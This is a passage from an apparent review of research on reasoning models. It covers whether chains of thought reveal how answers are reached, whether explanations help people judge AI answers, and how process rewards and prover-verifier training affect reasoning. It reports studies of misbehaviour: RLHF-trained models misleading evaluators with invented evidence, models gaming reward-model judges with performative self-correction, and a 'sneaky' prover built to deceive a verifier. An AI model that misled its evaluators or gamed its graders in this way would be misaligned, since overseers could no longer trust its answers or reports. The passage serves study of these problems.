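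In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in a chain of thought, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: with a probe, by forcing the model to answer at that point, and by asking another AI model which answer, if any, the text so far indicated. On MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while the other model could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder part of GPQA, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

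The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe and the AI reader improved. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, so on the hard questions the text revealed the answer about as fast as the probe could detect it inside the model. For GPT-OSS, the difference fell from 0.435 on MMLU to a still considerable 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. Stopping each chain once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

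Boppana and colleagues call the text "performative" when a model keeps writing without revealing that it is already confident. Their measurement doesn't establish this, since the model could be checking its favoured answer. They also found that expressions of doubt and sudden realisation appeared almost only in chains where the probe recorded large changes in the predicted answer. These phrases therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty, although they didn't consistently appear when the prediction changed.

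How hard a question is depends on the model. On MMLU, a probe could identify the full DeepSeek-R1's final answer soon after the chain of reasoning began. For a version with 1.5 billion weights, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the chain. Stronger models are also better at disregarding steps that someone else wrote. When Ikram and colleagues told models to continue a student's flawed working without correcting it, Claude Opus 4.6 still gave the right answer 70.4% of the time, compared with 34.4% for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6.

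As models improve, they will probably need written steps for fewer of the questions people ask them now. The steps are most likely to matter on problems near the limit of a model's ability, where the model is also most likely to be wrong and a reader will find the steps hardest to check.

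## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

People often have to decide whether to accept a model's answer without being able to check every step. An explanation helps with that decision only if it convinces them more often when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much it helps a reader who finds it convincing:

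odds that the answer is right after reading = odds before reading × (rate at which explanations convince when the answer is right / rate when it is wrong)

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. Its explanations convince a reader 90% of the time when the answer is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. When an explanation convinces the reader, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by 90/60, or 1.5, and rise to 6 to 1, or about 86%. If the explanations convinced the reader only 10% of the time when the answer was wrong, the odds would be multiplied by 9 and rise to 36 to 1, or about 97%. If they convinced the reader equally often in both cases, the odds would stay at 4 to 1.

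A reader who isn't convinced by an explanation also learns something about whether the answer is right. In the first example, the explanations fail to convince 10% of the time when the answer is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. For an unconvinced reader, the odds that the answer is right fall from 4 to 1 (80%) to even (50%).

Statisticians call the fraction a likelihood ratio. It shows why trust is a poor measure of an explanation's value, since an explanation can increase trust by making people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Appropriate trust means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so researchers have to measure both rates. They also need to know how well people do without an explanation, since people can reject some wrong answers unaided.

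### ChatGPT or Wikipedia

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to judge whether factual claims were true. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false, from a collection whose writers had tried to fool readers. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw ten Wikipedia passages for each claim. A third saw ChatGPT's verdict and a short explanation based on the same passages. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly.

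Overall, people got 74% of the claims right with explanations, 73% with passages and 59% with neither. They took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. The results differ when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT was right. The likelihood ratios in this table and those below are calculated from the published rates.

| What people saw | Agreed with ChatGPT when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
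|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 1.2 |
| Explanation | 87% | 65% | 1.3 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% | 1.5 |
| Passages | 79% | 46% | 1.7 |
| Arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 44% | 1.7 |

Three of the groups never saw ChatGPT's verdict, so for them "agreed" means reaching the same verdict. The explanations increased agreement by 26 points when ChatGPT was right and by 14 when it was wrong. When people agreed with ChatGPT after reading its explanation, they were right about 83% of the time. Accepting every verdict would have made them right about 78% of the time, and their own judgement did not raise their overall accuracy above that.

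The passages had a higher ratio, although people who read them judged only 54% of the claims correctly when ChatGPT was wrong. These claims were hard for everyone, but the passages didn't make readers more likely to choose the wrong verdict.

ChatGPT also wrote the arguments for and against each claim. People who read both sides agreed less often with its wrong verdicts, but also with its right ones. Weighting the results for right and wrong verdicts by how often ChatGPT was right gives an overall accuracy of about 69% with two-sided arguments and about 76% with one-sided explanations. If ChatGPT had been right only half the time, accuracy would have been higher with the two-sided arguments, at about 65% compared with 61%. So the better format depends on how reliable the model is. With 16 people per group, the smaller differences between formats could be due to chance.

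### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each person answered eight yes-or-no factual questions with help from a fictional AI system that was right on four of them. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
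|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

Without sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The ratios therefore don't apply to ordinary questions, but comparing the rows is still useful. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

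People seldom opened the sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the system was wrong, people who clicked still gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. That difference may simply be because the people who clicked were more careful.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. For example, when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, the system wrongly answered yes. Its explanation then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with the contradicted answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so other features of those questions may account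 for some of the difference.

Si and colleagues also found that when people rejected a wrong explanation from ChatGPT, the most common reason they gave was that it contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT labelled this false, then wrote that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx, a contradiction that readers could notice without knowing anything about Hughes.

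### Confidence without discrimination

Explanations can make people feel better informed without helping them judge whether an answer is right. In Kim and colleagues' study, people rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. Among responses with explanations but no sources, those with right answers averaged 5.52 and those with wrong answers averaged 5.51. Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When a wrong answer had no sources, 65.3% of people wanted to ask one if the answer came without an explanation, compared with 27.6% if it came with one.

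Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured this more directly. They showed answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to 301 people and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. They used AUC, as Cox and colleagues did for their probe, to measure how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. Guessing would give 0.5. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were right that the explanations did not convey.

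In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Some responses had no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which were right. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Both scores are low partly because the researchers assigned phrases such as "I am sure" and "I am not sure" regardless of the model's confidence.

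Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence. People's ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones better in these cases, so "I am not sure" can help when the model's confidence is low. The matched wording didn't help people give better answers to the multiple-choice questions, though. Most participants lacked the knowledge to find an alternative, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

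### Reading a reasoning model's chain of thought

These experiments all used short explanations from models that were not trained to reason at length. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people the full chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for problems from India's engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow much of the material but would usually struggle to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

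| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

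In a study by Palod and colleagues, reading the full chain of thought increased people's acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. People who read it judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as those who read arguments on both sides, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only the answer. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought are "persuasive but not informative" because they make people accept more answers whether or not they are right.

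The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, which increased acceptance in both cases. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the advantage of two-sided arguments over the chain of thought could easily be due to chance. The benefit was modest in every group. Even with the full chain of thought, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

People could not reliably tell what helped them. They said the chain of thought helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 56.5% of cases, compared with 83.0% for the one-sided argument. Yet a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written that argument after seeing the answer, so it was not a record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached it. People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the chain of thought helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%,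 compared with 66.7%).

### Which errors readers find

A chain of thought can be much more useful when a reader can check it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to look for mistakes in solutions by GPT-5. The solutions averaged about four steps, and the researchers had planted one wrong calculation or false premise in some of them. When the solution was a plain list of steps, people found the wrong step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in only 7.7% of sound solutions. When a reader reports an error in this format, the odds that the solution contains one therefore rise by a factor of about 12.

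That is far better than the ratios of 1.3 or 1.4 in the other studies, but the task was easier. People knew they were looking for a wrong step, the solutions were short, and the questions covered school arithmetic, simple logic and facts from a supplied text. Lim and colleagues cite Fok and Weld, who found that explanations help only when people can verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people verify only when it takes little effort. A four-step arithmetic solution meets both conditions, but an explanation of an entrance-exam problem that runs to thousands of words may meet neither.

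More structure didn't make checking easier. The most popular format overall, chosen by 26% of people, set out a plan and then carried it out. With it, people found 57.1% of the planted errors and reported errors in 19.2% of sound solutions. Each format received at most 50 judgements, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between 95.5% and 57.1% is large enough to take seriously. A developer who chose the format users liked best would probably have made checking harder.

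Whether people notice an error also depends on what kind it is. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture, a short moral scenario and a model's step-by-step judgement of it. The researchers had inserted an error into some of these chains of reasoning. People reported an error in 69.0% of chains with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step or premise. They also reported errors in 15.5% of sound chains. Readers can see a contradiction in the text and check an invented detail against the picture, but they have to work out for themselves that something is missing. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common kind of error in models' unedited chains.

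Tone also affected how carefully people read. Confident phrases such as "without doubt" reduced the odds that people would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. They didn't change how much people said they trusted the system, so a survey of trust alone would have missed the effect. Trust did vary with the quality of the reasoning, averaging 3.23 on a scale from 1 to 7 for sound chains of reasoning and 2.33 for those with contradictions.

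### Training for approval

Developers also use people's judgements to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings and reward the first model for outputs that the second predicts people will rate highly. If people approve of convincing wrong answers, this training can reward the model for writing them.

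Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people judge a model's outputs before and after such training. In one task, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. The researchers used two versions of the reward, one based on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. The 35 evaluators could read the passage but had only three minutes to judge an answer. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and the researchers imitated human approval by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

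| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs themselves became hardly any more accurate. If people accepted 90% of right answers both before and after training, training with the first reward would lower the likelihood ratio from about 2.2 to 1.4. A reader who was 80% sure that an answer was right before being convinced would then end up about 85% sure instead of 90%.

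The model's outputs had become harder to judge. The evaluators were as careful as before, still using the full three minutes on passages and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more believable. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Training had removed some of the contradictions that readers in the other studies used to catch mistakes.

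The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more complicated structure and fewer separate functions. Evaluators relied more on their own tests, typically three to five simple ones, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but evaluators usually needed only one test to expose that model's wrong programs.

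The models were small, with about 7 billion weights, and the time limits made careful checking difficult, so current systems may mislead people more or less often. The reward caused at least part of the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of predicted approval, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

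## Does rewarding sound steps produce more reliable answers?

Rewarding correct answers instead of human approval makes models less misleading, but the reward still doesn't depend on how they reach those answers. Suppose four of a model's 16 solutions to a problem end in the right answer. In two of them the model derives the answer properly, in one it recalls the answer and invents the steps, and in one it guesses. The scoring rule used to train DeepSeek-R1 gives all four the same score, about +1.73. If one of the 12 wrong solutions has nine good steps and a slip in the tenth, it scores about −0.58, and training makes all ten steps less likely.

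Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often this happens. They had an AI judge check every step in about 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. Half of the 388 solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step. An outcome reward would have reinforced every step in these 388 solutions, although 18.2% of the steps were wrong. It would also have penalised every step in the other solutions, although 49.9% of those steps were right. The 49.9% figure may overstate how much good work would be penalised, because they had told the judge to assume that earlier steps were correct. A step that properly continued from a mistake could therefore count as right.

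A process reward is meant to prevent this by rewarding good steps as well as, or instead of, a correct final answer. Someone or something must judge the steps, and that judge can be expensive, wrong or easy to fool.

### Wrong answers and wrong steps

In an early study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared process-based and outcome-based training on GSM8K, using a model with 70 billion weights. One version learned from its own solutions that had reached the right answer, as in STaR. Another learned to imitate worked solutions by people, which the researchers count as process-based training. Each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers chose one by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model, a second model trained to score solutions. For most versions, people checked the steps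 of 200 solutions that had reached the right answer.

| Trained on | Solution chosen by | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

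Learning from human steps hardly changed how often the answer was right, but it greatly reduced the number of right answers with wrong steps. The rates in the last column are uncertain because the checkers often disagreed. The first, 19.8%, would be 7.9% if both checkers had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses every two days. The version trained on final answers correctly found six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get 12. Training on final answers doesn't penalise that false statement, because 12 is correct.

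Of the two reward models in the table, the process reward model learned from people's judgements of whether the steps so far were right, while the outcome reward model learned only from whether each solution ended in the right answer. Yet the outcome model's predictions agreed more often with the human step labels (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suggest that checking the steps was easier for the model than working out the answer. Using its scores as the reward, instead of checking the final answer directly, cut the share of right answers whose solutions contained a wrong step from 12.4% to 5.5%. So a reward can favour sound steps without anyone labelling steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar idea deliberately, by training a model to judge whole solutions in the expectation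 that it will learn to check steps. This may work less well outside mathematics, because bad steps there are less likely to spoil the result.

Sound steps also made it easier to know when to withhold an answer. The version trained on human solutions had an error rate of 14.1%. When it declined the 30% of questions on which its chosen solution scored lowest, its error rate on the rest was 2.7%, about a fivefold reduction. Declining the same share of questions reduced the error rate only threefold for the version trained on final answers. This may be because a reward model is better at recognising wrong answers when bad steps don't also lead to right ones, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

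### Choosing among many solutions

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found that step labels could improve final answers too. They worked at OpenAI with models based on GPT-4 and collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH. Their process reward model estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution, so a single doubtful step can lower the score sharply. Five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77, but if one of them drops to 0.40, the score falls to 0.33.

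Choosing whichever of many solutions a process reward model scored highest gave the right answer to 78.2% of 500 test problems, clearly better than choosing with an outcome reward model or taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from science and mathematics exams released after the language model's pre-training data was collected, the process reward model reached 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

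The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. The models trained on step labels still performed better. Their explanation is that most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so learning that a solution failed teaches a model little about where it went wrong.

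This experiment shows that a reward model that checks steps is good at picking solutions with right answers. It did not test whether rewarding a model for good steps makes it write them, because the researchers never trained the model that wrote the solutions on the reward model's scores, and they judged the chosen solutions by their final answers.

### A marking scheme for each problem

Mang and colleagues tested whether rewarding sound steps makes a model write them. They gave each training problem its own marking scheme, or rubric, and built a "rubric reward model" in three stages:

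1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a ten-point rubric for the problem. The rubric must accept any valid method and list things a marker can observe, so it can't award points for "rigor". The researchers drop problems that Gemini gets wrong.
2. Gemini uses the rubric to score a range of solutions from 0 to 10.
3. A copy of Qwen3-4B learns to predict these scores. It first imitates Gemini's marking, then trains by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score| / 10. Predicting 7 when Gemini gave 9 earns 0.8.

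The instructions to Gemini use the example of proving that the points (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 4) form a square. The solver can earn one point for stating a strategy, six for establishing the necessary properties and three for linking them to the conclusion. Showing only that the four sides are equal doesn't earn all six, because a rhombus also has four equal sides.

The researchers then trained another copy of Qwen3-4B on about 9,000 problems, using the rubric score as its reward, and compared it with a copy trained on final answers. They used two measures. Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N solutions has the right answer. Verified Pass@N also requires the steps of the same solution to pass a check, which Gemini carried out here. The table shows the results on AIME 2024 with 1,024 attempts per problem. The Pass@1024 figures are calculated from the published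 gaps between the two measures.

| Reward | Pass@1024 | Verified Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Rubric score | 83.9% | 62.6% |

On this 30-problem test, the verified score rose from about 8 problems to about 19. This is a large gain in what the model can solve in 1,024 attempts, but a user usually sees only one solution. The rubric-trained model also did better with fewer attempts and on the other three tests, although its advantage in verified solutions was smaller.

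Miracle steps, in which a right result appears without a valid derivation, fell from 175 to 50, and cases of neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the model wrote longer solutions and so had more chances to make mistakes. On the problem about repeatedly reflecting and moving a point, for example, the rubric-trained model proved that two rounds return any point to its starting position, which the outcome-trained model had missed. It then miscalculated one point in an unnecessary final check.

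These counts overstate the method's benefit, because they leave out flawed solutions that Gemini had given full marks. Human readers found a much smaller change. They judged 33% of the rubric-trained model's 457 right answers to be false positives, compared with 38% for the outcome-trained model. The rubric-trained model produced more sound solutions, 304 compared with 251, but its right answers were almost as likely to have flawed steps. The difference in false positive rates could be due to chance. It could also understate the improvement, if the extra right answers came from harder problems or the remaining flaws were milder.

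Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the results, so it might have favoured solutions written to suit its scoring. The human check showed no sign of this, as Gemini wrongly rejected 17% of the sound solutions from the rubric-trained model and 16% of those from the other model. The improvement may have come from the rubrics or just from access to a much stronger model, and Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two. The natural comparison would have been to have Gemini score solutions directly, without rubrics, but they estimate that scoring every step would take about 200 calls per problem instead of one.

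The reward model also makes mistakes. 17.6% of the solutions it gave 10 out of 10 were false positives. It stayed fixed during training, so it could undervalue a valid method that the model discovered as it improved. All the experiments were in mathematics. Researchers have since built step checkers for science, medicine and, in *BioPRM* (2026), biological laboratory protocols, but a good checker in a new field doesn't guarantee that training on its judgements will work there.

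### Giving each step its own score

A single rubric score still treats all the steps in a solution alike. Xie and colleagues therefore linked each item in a rubric to the step it concerns. One of their problems gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and asks for xy + 1/(xy). Multiplying the equations gives

xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12

so the answer is 10. The rubric has three recommended steps, which share a budget of 0.8 points, and one pitfall, forgetting the 2, which costs 1 point. A solver who multiplies the equations in step 1 and forgets the 2 in step 2 earns about 0.27 for the first step and loses a point on the second. The method compares each step's total with the same-numbered step in other solutions to the problem, then adds the result to the ordinary outcome score for that step's tokens.

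The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests for two sizes of Qwen3.

| Reward | 8 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| Final answer (DAPO, a standard method) | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| One rubric score per solution | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Separate scores for steps | 72.5% | 75.8% |

Separate scores helped, but rewarding final answers accounts for most of the improvement over the untrained model.

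Xie and colleagues also report that all 14 right answers from their 8-billion-weight model on AIME 2025 came with entirely correct steps. The model attempted each of the 30 problems only once. When it was trained with one rubric score per solution, 10 of its 12 right answers had correct steps. The untrained model solved only four problems, also with correct steps. Xie and colleagues call the share of solutions with a right answer and right steps the "Faithful Reasoning Rate", but it doesn't measure whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer.

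### Pleasing the judge

A model trained on a judge's scores learns whatever raises them, including habits unrelated to good reasoning. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models can exploit a process reward model's systematic errors, and calls it problematic to rely on its scores as the main reward.

Xie and colleagues think their smaller model learned to put on a show of checking its work, because rubrics reward visible effort. Before training, it used phrases of self-correction 0.9 times per solution on average. Training with one rubric score per solution raised this to 25.4. In one geometry problem, the model reconsidered its work for more than 30,000 characters and ran out of space before answering. Scoring steps separately reduced the average to 14.8 and the share of solutions stuck in loops from 48.1% to 26.5%. But 56.8% of solutions were already stuck in loops before training, so the rubric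 reward can't have created the whole problem. The paper doesn't give the looping rate for the model trained on final answers, which would show how much of the extra self-correction came from the rubrics.

Judges also make mistakes. The one that Xie and colleagues used agreed with people on 89.3% of rubric items and on 80.7% of the steps containing those items. It also adds computation, because it has to read every solution the model writes during training. But the judge doesn't have to be very strong. With a judge of only 4 billion weights, average accuracy was 71.0%, still above the 69.0% for a single rubric score. Reward models can also fail on unfamiliar material. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing process reward models usually did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

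Programs can check reasoning steps in place of a learned judge, which can be fooled. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step judge brings back the weaknesses that checkable final answers had removed, and proposes that programs check the steps too. *Rubric as Reward*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, used a mixed rubric for logic problems. It combined the final answer, the format and the validity of each step, checked by the logic program Z3, with softer criteria such as completeness. A model with 3 billion weights scored 51.8% on 166 hard questions, 6.6 percentage points above the baseline, or about 11 more correct answers.

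Reinforcement learning improved results on the criteria that a program could check but worsened them on the others, which the paper calls an "optimization tax". Pleasing wording doesn't affect the score a program gives, but the program also can't reward qualities it doesn't measure. It also needs the steps in a form it can process, which is much easier to arrange for a logic puzzle than for legal or medical advice.

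### Proofs that come with a review

Checking the final answer doesn't work when the task is to write a proof. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, instead trained a model to find faults in proofs and then to judge its own work. Mathematicians first scored a set of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). A verifier model then learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score.

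This reward gave a verifier full credit for scoring a bad proof correctly, even if the faults it listed didn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model, a "meta-verifier", to check whether those faults were real and justified the score. After they added its feedback to the reward, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before.

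The proof-writing model has to review each of its own proofs. Let s be the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the score the model gives itself, and m the meta-verifier's rating of the review. If the format is correct, the reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

A model that writes a worthless proof and claims it is perfect scores 0. If it admits that the proof is worthless and correctly explains why, it scores 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate review scores 1. This scoring rewards a model for admitting failure, though much less than for succeeding, so it discourages the false claims of success that Petrov and colleagues saw in the USAMO test.

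Experts marked the final proofs for three competitions. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the faults in its proof.

Experts marked the proofs, so these results don't depend on the AI grader used to train the model. But the model used far more computation than an ordinary user would. It started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 reviews of each proof, then revised the best for up to 16 rounds. All three contests also took place before DeepSeek released the model, so its training data may have included solutions. Shao and colleagues show that a system trained this way can write and assess difficult proofs, but they don't separate the effect of the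 reward from that of the search.

### What outcome rewards do on their own

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding final answers already makes reasoning sounder. They were responding to the puzzling finding that models trained this way usually beat their untrained versions on the first attempt, but the untrained versions often catch up when both get many attempts. Some researchers concluded from this that the training only makes a model produce its existing good solutions more often.

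Wen and colleagues reply that many of the untrained model's extra right answers come from bad reasoning. Like Verified Pass@N, their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a right answer and a correct chain of thought. By this measure, an outcome-trained model with 32 billion weights beat its untrained version at every K up to 1,024.

They also offer a proof. Let p be the share of solutions with sound steps, α the chance that a sound solution ends in the right answer, β the same chance for an unsound one, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With many solutions per problem, the average training scores are

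sound solutions: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound solutions: −p(α − β)/σ

If 30% of solutions are sound, and sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9) while unsound ones do so 20% of the time (β = 0.2), sound solutions score about +1.00 on average and unsound ones about −0.43. Training should therefore make sound solutions more common, even though it also rewards lucky guesses. An unsound solution that reaches the right answer scores +1.20, the same as a sound one that does, but most unsound solutions reach a wrong answer, which lowers their average.

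The proof assumes that α is greater than β, and the pressure towards sound steps depends on the gap between them. If a model remembers the answer and writes it regardless of its steps, β approaches α and the pressure disappears. Outcome rewards should therefore improve the steps least where memorisation is strongest. They also had no clear benefit for the steps in one comparison by Uesato and colleagues. When the researchers further trained a model on final answers after training it on human solutions, wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, but the share of right answers with a wrong step went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference that could be chance.

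The experimental evidence for CoT-Pass@K depends on a judge with only 8 billion weights, although the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand. A judge's mistakes matter more when there are many attempts, for both CoT-Pass@K and Verified Pass@N. If a judge misses 3% of flawed solutions, as Gemini did for Mang and colleagues, and its mistakes are independent, it would accept at least one of 50 flawed solutions about 78% of the time.

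The two sets of results are compatible, because Wen and colleagues compare outcome training with no such training, while Mang and colleagues compare it with a process reward. Outcome rewards can make sound solutions more common, and process rewards can add to that gain. These results contradict both the claim that only process rewards improve reasoning and the claim that outcome rewards make them unnecessary. The evidence is mixed on whether process rewards make a right answer a better sign of sound steps. Uesato and colleagues found a large effect on school problems, but the human readers in the rubric experiment found little or none on harder ones.

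Better steps may still not describe how the model reached its answer. A solver that cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, but writes "divide top and bottom by 16", would get full marks from a judge that reads only the text. Training on those marks would reinforce the invalid cancelling along with the sound explanation.

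## Can models be trained to write reasoning that a weaker reader can check?

Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark the steps of a much weaker model. Developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to mark theirs, and the people who read those models' reasoning may have far less knowledge than the models. Some researchers therefore train a strong model to write solutions that a weaker model can check, and hope that people will find the solutions easier to check too.

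The idea comes from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains, a powerful prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier questions it before deciding whether to accept. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted two properties from this field to language models:

- Completeness: on every problem, a helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
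- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, whichever prover from the same family of models wrote it.

Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z to problem x has the right final answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. If h is the helpful prover and s is any prover, then for every problem x

completeness: c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1

soundness: if c(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0

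In the odds formula for convincing explanations, completeness keeps the rate for right answers high, and soundness keeps the rate for wrong answers low. A verifier needs both, because it could be complete just by accepting everything, or sound just by rejecting everything. A low average error isn't enough for soundness, which has to hold even when the prover is trying to deceive the verifier. Neural networks can't meet either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues aimed for a verifier that accepts most right solutions and resists a limited set of attacks.

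### Helpful and sneaky

The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, used models from the GPT-4 family. In their main experiment, developers had spent about a thousand times as much computation on pre-training the prover as on the verifier. The problems came from GSM8K and from about 100,000 similar ones that ChatGPT had written. Half were for training the prover and half for training the verifier. Each round of the game has three stages:

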